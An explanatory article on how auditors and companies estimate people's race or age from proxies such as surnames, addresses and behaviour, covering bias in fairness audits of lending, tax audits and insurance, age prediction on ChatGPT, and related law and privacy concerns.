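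Chen and colleagues checked this on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012. They hid each applicant's recorded race and estimated it from the racial mix of the applicant's census tract. Weighting applicants by these estimates understated the approval gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, because most people lived in tracts where lenders approved white applicants more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours.

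Hard assignment overstated the same gaps, and raising the cut-off from 50% to 90% overstated them more. At a high cut-off, the method labels applicants as Black only in heavily Black tracts, where lenders approved Black applicants less often than elsewhere. The 90% cut-off also left 63% of applicants without a label, compared with 6.5% at 50%. The lower cut-off gave better answers here because two errors happened to work in opposite directions, which may not be true in other data. For Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, who live in more mixed areas, hard assignment could overstate or understate the gaps.

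### When the data allow many answers

Collecting more records of the same kind does not remove these errors. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, consider an auditor with two files, one listing proxies and outcomes and the other, such as a census, listing proxies and groups. Neither file contains both a person's group and their outcome. They prove that even unlimited data of this kind generally cannot determine the gap between groups unless the proxy perfectly predicts either the group or the outcome.

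For the second lender, an auditor knows that in the rich area 70 of the 100 applicants belong to group a and 73 got loans. At least 43 of the successful applicants must belong to a (70 + 73 − 100), and at most 70 can. In the poor area, with 30 members of a and 27 approvals, the number is between 0 and 27. Group a therefore received between 43 and 97 of the 100 loans, so the gap in approval rates is between −14 and +94 points. Every value in that range that gives a whole number of loans fits the records. For the first lender, the same reasoning gives a gap of exactly 40 points, because that lender's decisions depend only on neighbourhood.

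A better proxy narrows the range. If the rich area had 95 members of group a and 5 of b, and the poor area had 5 of a and 95 of b, the same approvals would put the gap between 36 and 56 points. The auditor would then know which group did better, though not exactly by how much.

The general rule for one value of the proxy is

max(0, P(a | z) + P(Y = 1 | z) − 1) ≤ P(a and Y = 1 | z) ≤ min(P(a | z), P(Y = 1 | z))

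With two groups, adding up these limits over all values of z gives the narrowest possible range for the gap, given the data. Kallus and colleagues derive similar ranges for differences in error rates, such as the share of creditworthy applicants whom a lender turns down.

They tried the method on 14,903 mortgage applications from people earning up to $100,000, with county, income or both as the proxy. The ranges were wide. All of them contained the true gap, but none excluded a gap of zero. These proxies are weaker than a surname combined with an address, which the public mortgage file doesn't include.

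The method did better on an algorithm that recommends doses of the blood thinner warfarin. Some genes that affect how much warfarin a patient needs also differ in frequency between races, so they predict both the group and the outcome. With those genes as the proxy, the range showed that the algorithm was less likely to recognise the need for a high dose in Asian patients than in other patients. It could not show whether white or Black patients did better.

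### How surnames can correct the estimate

To get a single figure, an auditor has to make an assumption that they can't confirm from the two files. Weighting assumes that race makes no difference to the outcome among people with the same surname and address. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues proposed BIRDiE (Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation), which Xin and colleagues describe in their paper on insurance. BIRDiE assumes instead that surname makes no difference to the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place and share the same other recorded characteristics.

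A small example shows how that helps. Suppose that in one neighbourhood 80% of the people with surname S belong to group a, as do 30% of the people with surname T. A lender approves 66% of the first set and 56% of the second. If x and y are the approval rates for groups a and b, and surnames have no effect of their own, then

0.8x + 0.2y = 0.66

0.3x + 0.7y = 0.56

The solution is x = 0.70 and y = 0.50, a gap of 20 points. If equal numbers of people have each surname, weighting would give a gap of only about 5 points, because it assumes that people with the same surname do equally well whatever their group. BIRDiE solves the same kind of problem for many surnames and places at once, starting from BISG probabilities.

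Which assumption is more believable depends on how people make the decision. A car dealer who meets customers in person can treat Black customers worse than white customers with the same name and address. That breaks the assumption behind weighting but not the one behind BIRDiE. An employer who rejects applicants because their names sound Black breaks BIRDiE's assumption, since two Black applicants with different surnames would then have different chances. Any link between surname and wealth that the records don't capture would also break BIRDiE's assumption.

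### Who gets audited

The largest study of this kind concerns the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which does not record taxpayers' race. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, examined about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and the 780,000 audits that followed. They estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from first name, surname and census block group, an area of 600 to 3,000 people. All three were available for 73% of returns, and they used whichever were available for the rest.

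Weighting gave an audit rate of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for everyone else, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The second estimate came from a regression, which fits a straight line to audit rates against the probability of being Black. The line's slope, which is the predicted difference between someone certain to be Black and someone certain not to be, was 1.34 points. If the true gap lies between the two estimates, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

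The true gap lies between the weighting and regression figures if two conditions hold. Weighting gives too low a figure if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others with the same estimated probability of being Black. The regression gives too high a figure if, among taxpayers of the same race, those with a higher estimated probability face more audits. The second condition could hold because Black people with more distinctively Black names tend to have lower incomes, and audit rates fall as income rises over part of the income range.

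The conditions can fail. For Chen's second lender, approvals rise from 27% to 73% as the probability of belonging to group a goes from 0.3 to 0.7. The regression's slope is 46 / 0.4, which implies a gap of 115 percentage points, although a real gap cannot exceed 100. Weighting gives 18.4 points. Both estimates are above the true gap of 10 points.

Elzayn and colleagues therefore checked the conditions by matching about 2.5 million taxpayers to the race reported in North Carolina's voter files, and found that both held. Because voters in one state may not resemble taxpayers everywhere, the researchers also reweighted the sample to match the whole country and repeated the test in six other states, with similar results. A separate working paper by Derby and colleagues found the disparity in a national sample of residents of certain tax-subsidised apartments whose race was on record. The limits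 that Kallus and colleagues propose do not need these conditions, but here they were too wide to show which group the IRS audited more often. So the narrower range is only as reliable as the voter check, though that check is unusually thorough.

The method did not work for taxpayers who didn't claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low- and middle-income workers. The researchers could not confirm the second condition for this group, and in North Carolina the group's true gap was slightly larger than the regression's figure, which should have been the upper limit. The gap is small, though, at roughly 0.1 to 0.2 points.

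Among people who claimed the credit, the gap in audit rates was between 1.96 and 2.90 percentage points, and differences within this group accounted for about 70% of the overall disparity. The IRS selects most of these returns automatically, without race as an input. Black claimants underreported more tax on average, but the IRS also audited them more often than other claimants who had underreported similar amounts.

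To find out why, the researchers simulated different selection rules using nearly 72,000 audits that the IRS had conducted on randomly chosen taxpayers. A rule that looked for the most unpaid tax of any kind would have audited Black claimants less often than others. A rule that looked only for wrongly claimed credits, which is closer to what the IRS says its main programme does, audited them more often. The claimants who hid the most tax were usually people with unreported business income, and they were disproportionately not Black. Black claimants more often broke the rules about which children a taxpayer may claim. The simulations linked the gap to the choice of which errors to look for, which the IRS could defend or change. The estimate of the gap alone could not have identified that choice.

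Several of the same researchers extended the method to other measures, such as gaps in false positive rates, in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (Elzayn, Black and colleagues). They assume that an organisation knows the true group of a small share of people and has only probabilities for the rest. The organisation can use the small sample to check the conditions the method relies on. In tests on voter records and the COMPAS data, their limits were up to 5.5 times tighter than those of earlier methods. However, someone has to collect real answers from part of the population, and those people must resemble the rest.

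### Insurance prices in North Carolina

Many auditors run a regression that treats estimated race as if it were actual race and includes other factors, such as age. Xin and colleagues tested this with the 1.85 million North Carolina voters whose race they had estimated by hard assignment. They matched each voter to the average monthly car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age group and sex in the same ZIP code. The standard driver had a clean record, good credit and a 2017 Honda Accord, so race could affect the premium only through where people live, their age and their sex. The figures are the extra dollars a month each group paid compared with white drivers.

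| Group | Reported race | Effect of mixed labels alone | Estimated race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |
| Other | 2.53 | 1.33 | 2.93 |

The middle column shows the result if, within each race, labelling errors were unrelated to price. About a fifth of the people labelled Black were white, which lowers that label's average to $2.08 above the true average for white drivers. Black drivers and others mislabelled as white raise the white label's average by $0.37. The gap between the labels is therefore $1.71, a third less than the true gap. Because the white group is by far the largest, it dilutes every other group's figure.

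The last column shows that the actual estimate for Black drivers was higher than the true figure, because the labeling errors follow a pattern. The method tends to label white drivers in mostly Black ZIP codes, who pay those areas' higher premiums, as Black, and Black drivers in mostly white ZIP codes, who pay lower premiums, as white. Hard assignment makes the same mistake with Chen's first lender, and here the effect outweighed the dilution. After adjusting for age, sex and each area's income, poverty and unemployment, the gap for Black drivers was $1.74 with reported race and $2.27 with estimated race. For the other groups, the two gaps differed by about five cents or less.

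These premiums are a website's averages for the same imaginary driver, so the study is weak evidence of what insurers really charge Black customers. It does show that an auditor can't assume errors in estimating race always hide a disparity. Weighting would probably have done much better than hard assignment here, because ZIP code, age and sex fully determine the premium and the estimates of race already used ZIP code.

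### Checking predictions with estimated groups

An auditor may want to know whether a model's risk scores are accurate for each group, which is what multicalibration requires for a long list of groups at once. Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, show how to limit the possible error for the true groups when only estimated ones are available. The worst error for a true group is at most the error measured for its estimated version, plus

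min(e, √(M × e))

where e is the share of people whom the estimate puts on the wrong side of the group's boundary, and M is the model's average squared error. If the estimate is wrong about 12% of people and M is 0.03, the extra term is 0.06. It shrinks when either the group estimates or the model's predictions improve.

An organisation can't reduce e without better information about people's groups, but it can recalibrate the model for the estimated groups. The researchers tried this with a decision tree in three tests:

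| Task | Hidden information | Largest possible error before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting incomes above $50,000 in California | Race | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Predicting public health insurance | Sex | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Detecting fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays | Race and sex | 0.42 | 0.13 |

The guarantee is weaker for small groups. The measure averages a group's errors over the whole population, so a group that makes up 5% of people can never score above 0.05, even if the model is wrong about every member. Any group smaller than 13% of the population therefore meets a limit of 0.13 no matter how the model treats it. The limit is useful for groups such as women, but much less so for Black women or Asian men, for whom the researchers also built estimated groups.

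### A system in daily use

Some companies now measure such gaps routinely. To settle a lawsuit by the US housing department, Meta agreed in 2022 to build a system for reducing racial disparities in who sees its advertisements. That system uses a form of BISG. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026), by LinkedIn researchers, describes the company's version. Only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have told the company their race, and because they volunteered the information, they may not resemble the other members. The researchers tried to correct for this statistically, but they could establish only the direction of a gap, not its size.

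LinkedIn therefore uses BISG probabilities and the weighted estimate, without assigning anyone to a single race. One team holds the probabilities and another holds the results of the AI system under test. They exchange only encrypted data, match the records without seeing each other's lists, and decrypt only the totals. The software then deletes the individual records. It also replaces about 5% of the races that members report with a different race chosen at random before using them, so that nobody can work out from repeated tests what a particular member reported.

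One of the tests takes pairs of people ranked next to each other and checks whether the higher-ranked person turned out to be the better match for the search, whichever groups the two probably belong to. In a system that ranks members, the test found no sign that Black, Hispanic and Native American members, taken together, ranked too high or too low in the top six positions.

LinkedIn's encryption protects privacy but doesn't correct errors in the weighting. If members with the same surname and location fare differently because of their race, the estimate will tend to understate the gap, so finding no disparity is weaker evidence than finding a large one. The company could check this by comparing weighted estimates with reported race for the 6% who answered, though volunteers may not show the same pattern as everyone else.

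### The Ally case and the argument over proxies

The argument over proxies became political with car loans. Car dealers often arrange their customers' loans and may be able to add to the interest rate the lender quotes. In December 2013 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and the Justice Department took action against Ally, a major car lender, over prices that they said discriminated against minority borrowers. Ally paid $98 million, including $80 million for the borrowers. It had no record of its customers' race, so the government used BISG to estimate it. Similar actions against Honda's finance arm, Fifth Third Bank and Toyota's finance arm followed in 2015 and 2016.

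Republican staff on the House Financial Services Committee attacked BISG in a series of reports and called it "junk science". A study for the American Financial Services Association, a lenders' trade group, tested BISG on mortgages, where applicants' race is known, and found that it exaggerated racial gaps. A separate study of mortgages by Yan Zhang reached the same conclusion. In 2018 Congress cancelled the CFPB's guidance on car lending.

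Chen and colleagues studied the question because of this dispute, and their results partly support the critics. Hard assignment does tend to exaggerate gaps between white borrowers and Black or Hispanic ones, and an agency that chooses its own cut-off can change the answer considerably. But this objection applies only to hard assignment. Weighting by the same probabilities usually underestimates the gap, and one would expect this with car loans because the dealer can see the customer. Neither result shows how large the gap at Ally was. An agency could have made its case much stronger by reporting estimates that err in opposite directions, together with a check on borrowers whose race it knew.

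### Where US rules are heading

Such gaps matter in law mainly because of *disparate impact*, the theory that a neutral policy can be unlawful if it harms a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. *Disparate treatment* means treating someone differently because of their group. It is hard to accuse a lender of disparate treatment if its algorithm never sees race, so a claim against it usually depends on a measured gap.

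The federal government has retreated from disparate-impact claims. In April 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 told agencies to make enforcing disparate-impact rules a low priority and to review pending cases that relied on them, including lending cases. In November 2025, the CFPB proposed changing Regulation B to state that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main law against lending discrimination, does not allow disparate-impact claims. Neither step changed the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that people can bring disparate-impact claims under that act, and private plaintiffs can sue without a federal agency's permission.

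Some states have moved the other way on insurance. Colorado has drafted tests for insurers under a 2021 law, and New York's insurance regulator has addressed insurers' use of AI and outside consumer data in Circular Letter No. 7. According to Xin and colleagues, such frameworks let insurers use accepted statistical methods to infer a customer's protected group when they have no direct record of it. Colorado's draft compares prices after adjusting for approved factors such as age and sex. This method resembles the regression that overestimated the gap for Black drivers in North Carolina by about 30%. With other data, the same regression could underestimate the gap.

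Xin and colleagues recommend that regulators treat such a test as a reason to investigate further, not as proof of discrimination. They also point to a way to avoid guessing people's race, which a British government study has explored. A trusted third party would hold people's own answers about race and run the comparison, and the insurer would see only the result. Customers would still have to be willing to answer.

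## May a system treat a person according to its guess about their group?

An auditor can estimate applicants' race from their surnames and addresses to compare a lender's approval rates by race. The auditor doesn't have to decide what race any applicant is, and the estimate for one applicant has no effect on that applicant. The lender could also use the estimate to set the applicant's interest rate. Regulators and companies often allow the estimates in audits but forbid using them to set rates.

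Guessing a person's group to make a decision about them differs from guessing it for an audit, partly because of who bears the errors. A wrong guess in a decision falls entirely on one person, while in an audit it shifts the total only slightly, though many errors in the same direction can still distort it. Auditors also look for signs that race affects decisions, whereas a lender who acted on the guess would make race affect them. US lenders generally may neither ask about an applicant's race nor use it, according to *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods for missing group data. LinkedIn also keeps the two uses separate when it tests its own systems.

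### When a check leads to different decisions

Suppose an audit that guesses applicants' race finds that a lender turns down Black applicants more often than others, partly because it penalises short gaps in employment. If the lender stops penalising those gaps for everyone, two applicants with the same file still get the same answer. Guesses about thousands of people led to the change, but no applicant's result depends on the guess about her.

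The lender could instead lower the passing score from 600 to 580 for anyone its software labels Black. If the labels were as accurate as those researchers gave North Carolina's voters, about 26% of the people held to the lower score would not be Black, and 35% of Black applicants would still be held to the higher one. A white applicant who scored 590 could complain that the lender refused him because of race, and a Black applicant with the same score could complain that her surname had excluded her from a policy meant for people like her.

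A good test is whether the decision would change if only the guess changed. Lowering the score for some applicants fails this test, and dropping the penalty for everyone passes it. Someone who loses out under the new rule may still object that the lender chose it for its effect on a racial group, but the rule is the same for everyone.

### How online services guess a user's age

Companies openly treat people according to a guess about whether they are under 18. *Explaining age assurance* (Rijo, 2026) describes methods for establishing a user's age, including identity documents, facial analysis, behavioural signals and asking the user. Checking ages online is now a legal duty in the UK, the EU, Australia and some US states.

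A guess about age is easier to defend than a guess about race. A lender that used race would do so to predict something else, such as default. A service that restricts minors needs to know the user's age itself, because the rules protect everyone under 18, however mature they are. It is uncertain only about which group the user belongs to, and most adults can prove their age.

Some services estimate age from a photograph or video frame, without trying to identify the person. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has recorded an average error of 3.08 years for such software, according to Rijo's *Explaining facial age estimation* (2026). With errors of that size, a 17-year-old can easily pass for 20. A common safeguard, Challenge-25, sends people who look younger than 25 to another check. This makes it harder for minors to pass as adults, but it also means many adults in their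 early twenties have to take the second check.

OpenAI first estimates a ChatGPT user's age from behaviour rather than a face. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists as signals the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day when it is active and how its use changes over time. The help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics a user discusses. The estimate can override the date of birth a user gave at sign-up, and it can change later.

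Since August 2026, OpenAI has automatically moved anyone it estimates to be under 18 into a separate version of ChatGPT, described in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). This version encourages students to work through problems instead of giving them answers, and it restricts material such as graphic violence and sexual role play. Their accounts stay active, without advertisements.

OpenAI announced its plans to predict users' ages in September 2025, shortly after the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company. According to NYU Stern's *AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025), OpenAI promised to "prioritize safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teens". In *Building towards age prediction*, OpenAI admitted that even the most advanced systems would sometimes struggle to predict age, and that it would place users in the under-18 version when it was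 not confident about their age.

### Choosing a cut-off

A company that restricts people when it is unsure has to decide how unsure it must be. Suppose that treating a minor as an adult is nine times as bad as treating an adult as a minor. If p is the probability that a user is a minor, restricting the account has an average cost of 1 − p, because the user may be an adult. Leaving it unrestricted has an average cost of 9p. The service should therefore restrict the account if

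9p > 1 − p, or p > 0.1

In general, if missing a minor is K times as bad as restricting an adult, the cut-off is 1/(1 + K).

Take an imaginary service with 10,000 users, 10% of them minors, whose software sorts accounts by how strongly the signals point to a teenager.

| Signals | Minors | Adults | Probability of being a minor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly suggest a teenager | 700 | 300 | 70% |
| Partly suggest a teenager | 200 | 800 | 20% |
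| Mixed | 75 | 1,425 | 5% |
| Suggest an adult | 25 | 6,475 | 0.4% |

With a cut-off of 10%, the service restricts everyone in the top two rows, which means 900 minors and 1,100 adults. Those adults are 12% of all its adult users and 55% of the people it restricts. It misses 100 minors. If missing a minor is nine times as bad as restricting an adult, the errors total 1,100 + 9 × 100 = 2,000. A cut-off of 50% would restrict only 300 adults but miss 300 minors, for a total of 3,000. If that weighting is right, the 10% cut-off is the better rule, even though it is wrong about most of the people it restricts.

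The result depends heavily on the base rate. If only 2% of users were minors and the software worked equally well, the second row would contain 40 minors and about 870 adults. A user in that row would have about a 4% chance of being a minor, so the service should restrict only the top row. If it kept restricting both rows, 87% of the restricted users would be adults.

Regulators may limit how often a system makes errors instead of deciding how bad each error is. CaraComp's *Meta Age Verification* (2026), an article from a seller of face-recognition software, reports that the rules for Meta let it mistake up to 3% of users aged 13 to 15, and up to 10% of those aged 16 and 17, for adults. In the example, missing no more than 3% of the minors means restricting the third row as well. That restricts 2,525 adults, or 28% of them, and is worthwhile only if missing a minor is more than 19 times as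 bad as restricting an adult. A limit on missed minors thus implies a judgement about how much inconvenience adults should bear. A company could meet any such limit by restricting everyone, so regulators should also limit how many adults it restricts.

### What tests of age prediction have found

OpenAI's system at times classed about 12% of minors as adults, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. ChatGPT has about 100 million users under 18 each week, so at that rate the system would misclassify about 12 million of them. These errors were one of the problems OpenAI faced in planning an adult mode with erotic chats, which it postponed indefinitely in March 2026.

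The children's media organisation Common Sense Media tested the system. Fowler (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that its testers used accounts registered to adults and sent about 1,000 messages that suggested they were teenagers, mentioning puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. After a week, ChatGPT had not moved any of the accounts to the teen version.

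The test is limited because the testers were only posing as teenagers, and a week may be too short for a system that relies partly on long-term patterns. Their questions about puberty and homework are also ones that parents and teachers ask. But the testers then wrote repeatedly that they were 13, which is much stronger evidence, and the accounts remained classified as adult. ChatGPT began one reply with "At 13", so the chatbot had used the information that its age system failed to act on. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026), an audit of AI chatbots, similarly found that they could estimate a user's age but took no action when they identified a child, contrary to their companies' policies.

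Errors in the other direction are harder to count. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teen version. Neither OpenAI's January announcement nor its help page gives a rate for this error, so outsiders cannot tell how many adults the company restricts for each minor it protects.

### How a misjudged adult can correct the guess

An adult in the teen version can prove his age through Persona, an outside verification company. Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or, in some countries, both. OpenAI says that Persona deletes these within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an estimated age. OpenAI stops predicting a user's age once he has verified it, and people who object to the prediction can write to its privacy team. Some users can also avoid the prediction by verifying their age in advance.

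A selfie check is also a guess, so a 19-year-old who looks 16 may fail again and need an identity document. TechRadar notes that many people's main complaint is having to give more personal details to overturn a chatbot's mistake. Appeals also correct only the error of treating adults as minors, because a teenager mistaken for an adult has little reason to report it.

An easy appeal lowers the best cut-off. Suppose every misjudged adult proves their age, and doing so is a fifth as bad as staying restricted. The cut-off then falls from 10% to 0.2 / (0.2 + 9), or about 2%. In the example, the service would also restrict the third row, and the number of adults who have to send a selfie or an identity document would rise from 1,100 to 2,525. Each person's burden is smaller, but the service collects sensitive material from more than twice as many people. The figure of a fifth is too low for anyone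 who lacks a suitable document or does not want to give a company a scan of their face.

A service can also ask everyone for proof of age before they start, instead of guessing. Fowler wants OpenAI either to do this or to identify teenagers much faster. With proof required from everyone, nobody would be singled out for seeming childish, but all 9,000 adults in the example would have to prove their age. If they wouldn't mind much, this is the fairer system. Losing anonymity may be a serious drawback, though, for a service that many people use for private questions.

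### Correcting a model with guessed groups

Developers also use guesses about race or sex to make their models fairer. They can change the training data, add a fairness requirement during training, or adjust the model's results afterwards. All three usually require knowing people's groups.

*Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty* (2025) compares six bias mitigation methods on three datasets while varying how often the guesses about race or sex were right. With reasonably accurate guesses, the corrected models were fairer than the best uncorrected one and about as accurate. The method least sensitive to wrong guesses was the *disparate impact remover*, which alters the recorded features until their distribution is the same in every group.

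It matters which people the guesses get wrong, as well as how many. The same paper cites earlier work by Awasthi and colleagues, who built several models to guess people's groups. All were between 82% and 85% accurate, but they gave different estimates of how fair a system was because they were wrong about different people.

Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji (2023), in *Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime*, separate confident guesses from uncertain ones. Their neural network guesses each person's group several times, with random parts switched off each time. They count a guess as uncertain if the answers vary a lot. They then train the main model to treat the groups equally, but apply this requirement only to people whose group the network guessed confidently.

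Applying a fairness requirement to uncertain guesses could reduce accuracy more for the same gain in fairness. On five datasets, leaving uncertain guesses out of the requirement gave a significantly better balance of accuracy and fairness than ordinary guessing, and on most of them it also beat using people's real groups. Models trained only on people whose group was uncertain, without any fairness requirement, also tended to be fairer. Kenfack and colleagues' explanation is that a model can hardly discriminate against people whose data do not reveal their group.

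That explanation depends on the model having only the information the guesser had, so it does not cover a car dealer who meets customers in person. Dropping uncertain cases can also distort an audit, as the strict cut-off did in the mortgage study.

Bharti, Yi and Sulam, in *Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors*, ask how large the true gap between groups could be when a developer has only guesses about who belongs to each. Suppose 1,000 loan applicants would all repay, and a lender's software labels 500 of them A and 500 B. Everyone labelled A belongs to A, but so do 50 of those labelled B, so the real groups have 550 and 450 members. The lender approves 300 people with each label, so the approval rates look equal.

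If the lender rejected all 50 mislabelled people, it approved 55% of group A (300/550) and 67% of group B (300/450), a gap of 12 points. If it approved all 50, the rates are 64% and 56%, a gap of 8 points the other way. The lender can't tell which is true. Approving 311 of the people labelled A instead of 300 makes the worst possible gap about 10 points in either direction. So treating the guessed groups equally does not minimise the worst possible gap when the guessing errors are lopsided. But the change could widen the real gap, from 8 points to 10 if the lender had approved all 50.

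Kenfack and colleagues use guesses about people's groups only in training, so nobody has to guess a new applicant's group. Under Bharti and colleagues' method, the final decision depends directly on a guess about the applicant's group, even though the model's developer may think of the correction as a fairness check.

The method in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Lin and Booth, 2026) uses probabilities of group membership instead of labels. It subtracts from each recorded feature the part that those probabilities predict. Suppose the average income is $60,000 in group A and $40,000 in group B, and an applicant is 30% likely to belong to A. Her expected income is 0.3 × 60,000 + 0.7 × 40,000, or $46,000. If she earns $50,000, the model uses the $4,000 difference. If she were simply assigned to B, the difference would be $10,000.

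Using probabilities avoids the sudden jump at a cut-off, but the same salary still counts for more or less depending on the applicant's probable group. Lin and Booth's method finds the groups by clustering the data, without anyone's real group to check against. One of their ways of choosing a grouping is to pick the one with the smallest differences in outcome. A grouping unrelated to race could do well on that measure, and correcting for it would do nothing about racial disparities.

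### Methods that need no group labels

Developers can avoid guessing people's groups by finding whichever set of people a model serves worst and improving its results for them. But Wang and colleagues warn that this set may consist mostly of misclassified cases rather than people from a disadvantaged community. Outliers can then have a large influence on the model.

Another approach, called individual fairness, requires a model to give similar people similar predictions, but someone has to define "similar". If two applicants have the same income but one has less savings because her family could not help her, it isn't obvious whether a lender should treat them as similar. Wang and colleagues add that enforcing the same consistency for everyone can affect some groups more than others and widen the gaps between them.

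These methods can improve a model without recording or guessing anyone's race, but a regulator still needs some information about race to know whether Black applicants in particular are better off.

### Privacy and the harm of a wrong label

European law mainly distinguishes between sensitive and other data, rather than between using a guess to check a system and using it to decide how to treat a person. *Proxy Fairness under the European Data Protection Regulation and the AI Act* (Papageorgiou, 2024) starts from the GDPR's special protection for sensitive data, which covers information revealing ethnic origin, religion or health. Age is not on the list, which is one reason guessing it faces fewer legal obstacles.

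The EU's Court of Justice has held that ordinary data count as sensitive if they can indirectly reveal sensitive information. On Papageorgiou's reading, a surname or postcode becomes sensitive when a company uses it to infer ethnicity. The inference is sensitive too, even if it is wrong, so a company that wrongly records a woman as probably Roma can't defend itself by pointing out that she isn't Roma.

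The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data if this is strictly necessary to correct bias as well as detect it. But a provider that wants to guess people's ethnicity has to compare guessing with less intrusive ways of reaching the same goal, such as asking them.

Papageorgiou finds arguments for both guessing a person's group and asking them, and thinks the right choice depends on the case. Guessing uses more data about each person and takes away their control over how others describe them. Asking gives more accurate results but creates a list of people's ethnicity, which is easier to misuse than a file of surnames because a thief doesn't have to work out who belongs to which group. Governments have used population records to persecute people because of their race or religion. She also notes that estimates made only for a whole dataset,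 such as the share of women in it, may not count as information about any individual, which gives companies a legal reason to limit their checks to totals.

A wrong label can harm someone even if it costs her no money. An adult wrongly placed in ChatGPT's teen version receives an email and can appeal, but a person whom a fairness tool has wrongly labelled white may never learn of it and has no chance to correct it. Guessing can also override a choice to keep something private. According to Wang and colleagues, only 14% of Meta's teenage users share their complete profiles. If a company asks for someone's race and she declines to answer, inferring it from her surname makes her refusal pointless.

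For race, these objections favour asking a sample of people who are free to refuse, and keeping their answers from anyone who makes decisions about them. Volunteers may be unrepresentative, so an auditor may still need to guess other people's race. Those guesses do least harm if the auditor deletes them once the totals are known. Age is different, because a service that must protect minors has to decide about each user. It can still tell people when it has guessed their age, let them correct the guess easily, and publish how often it mistakes adults for minors and minors for adults.
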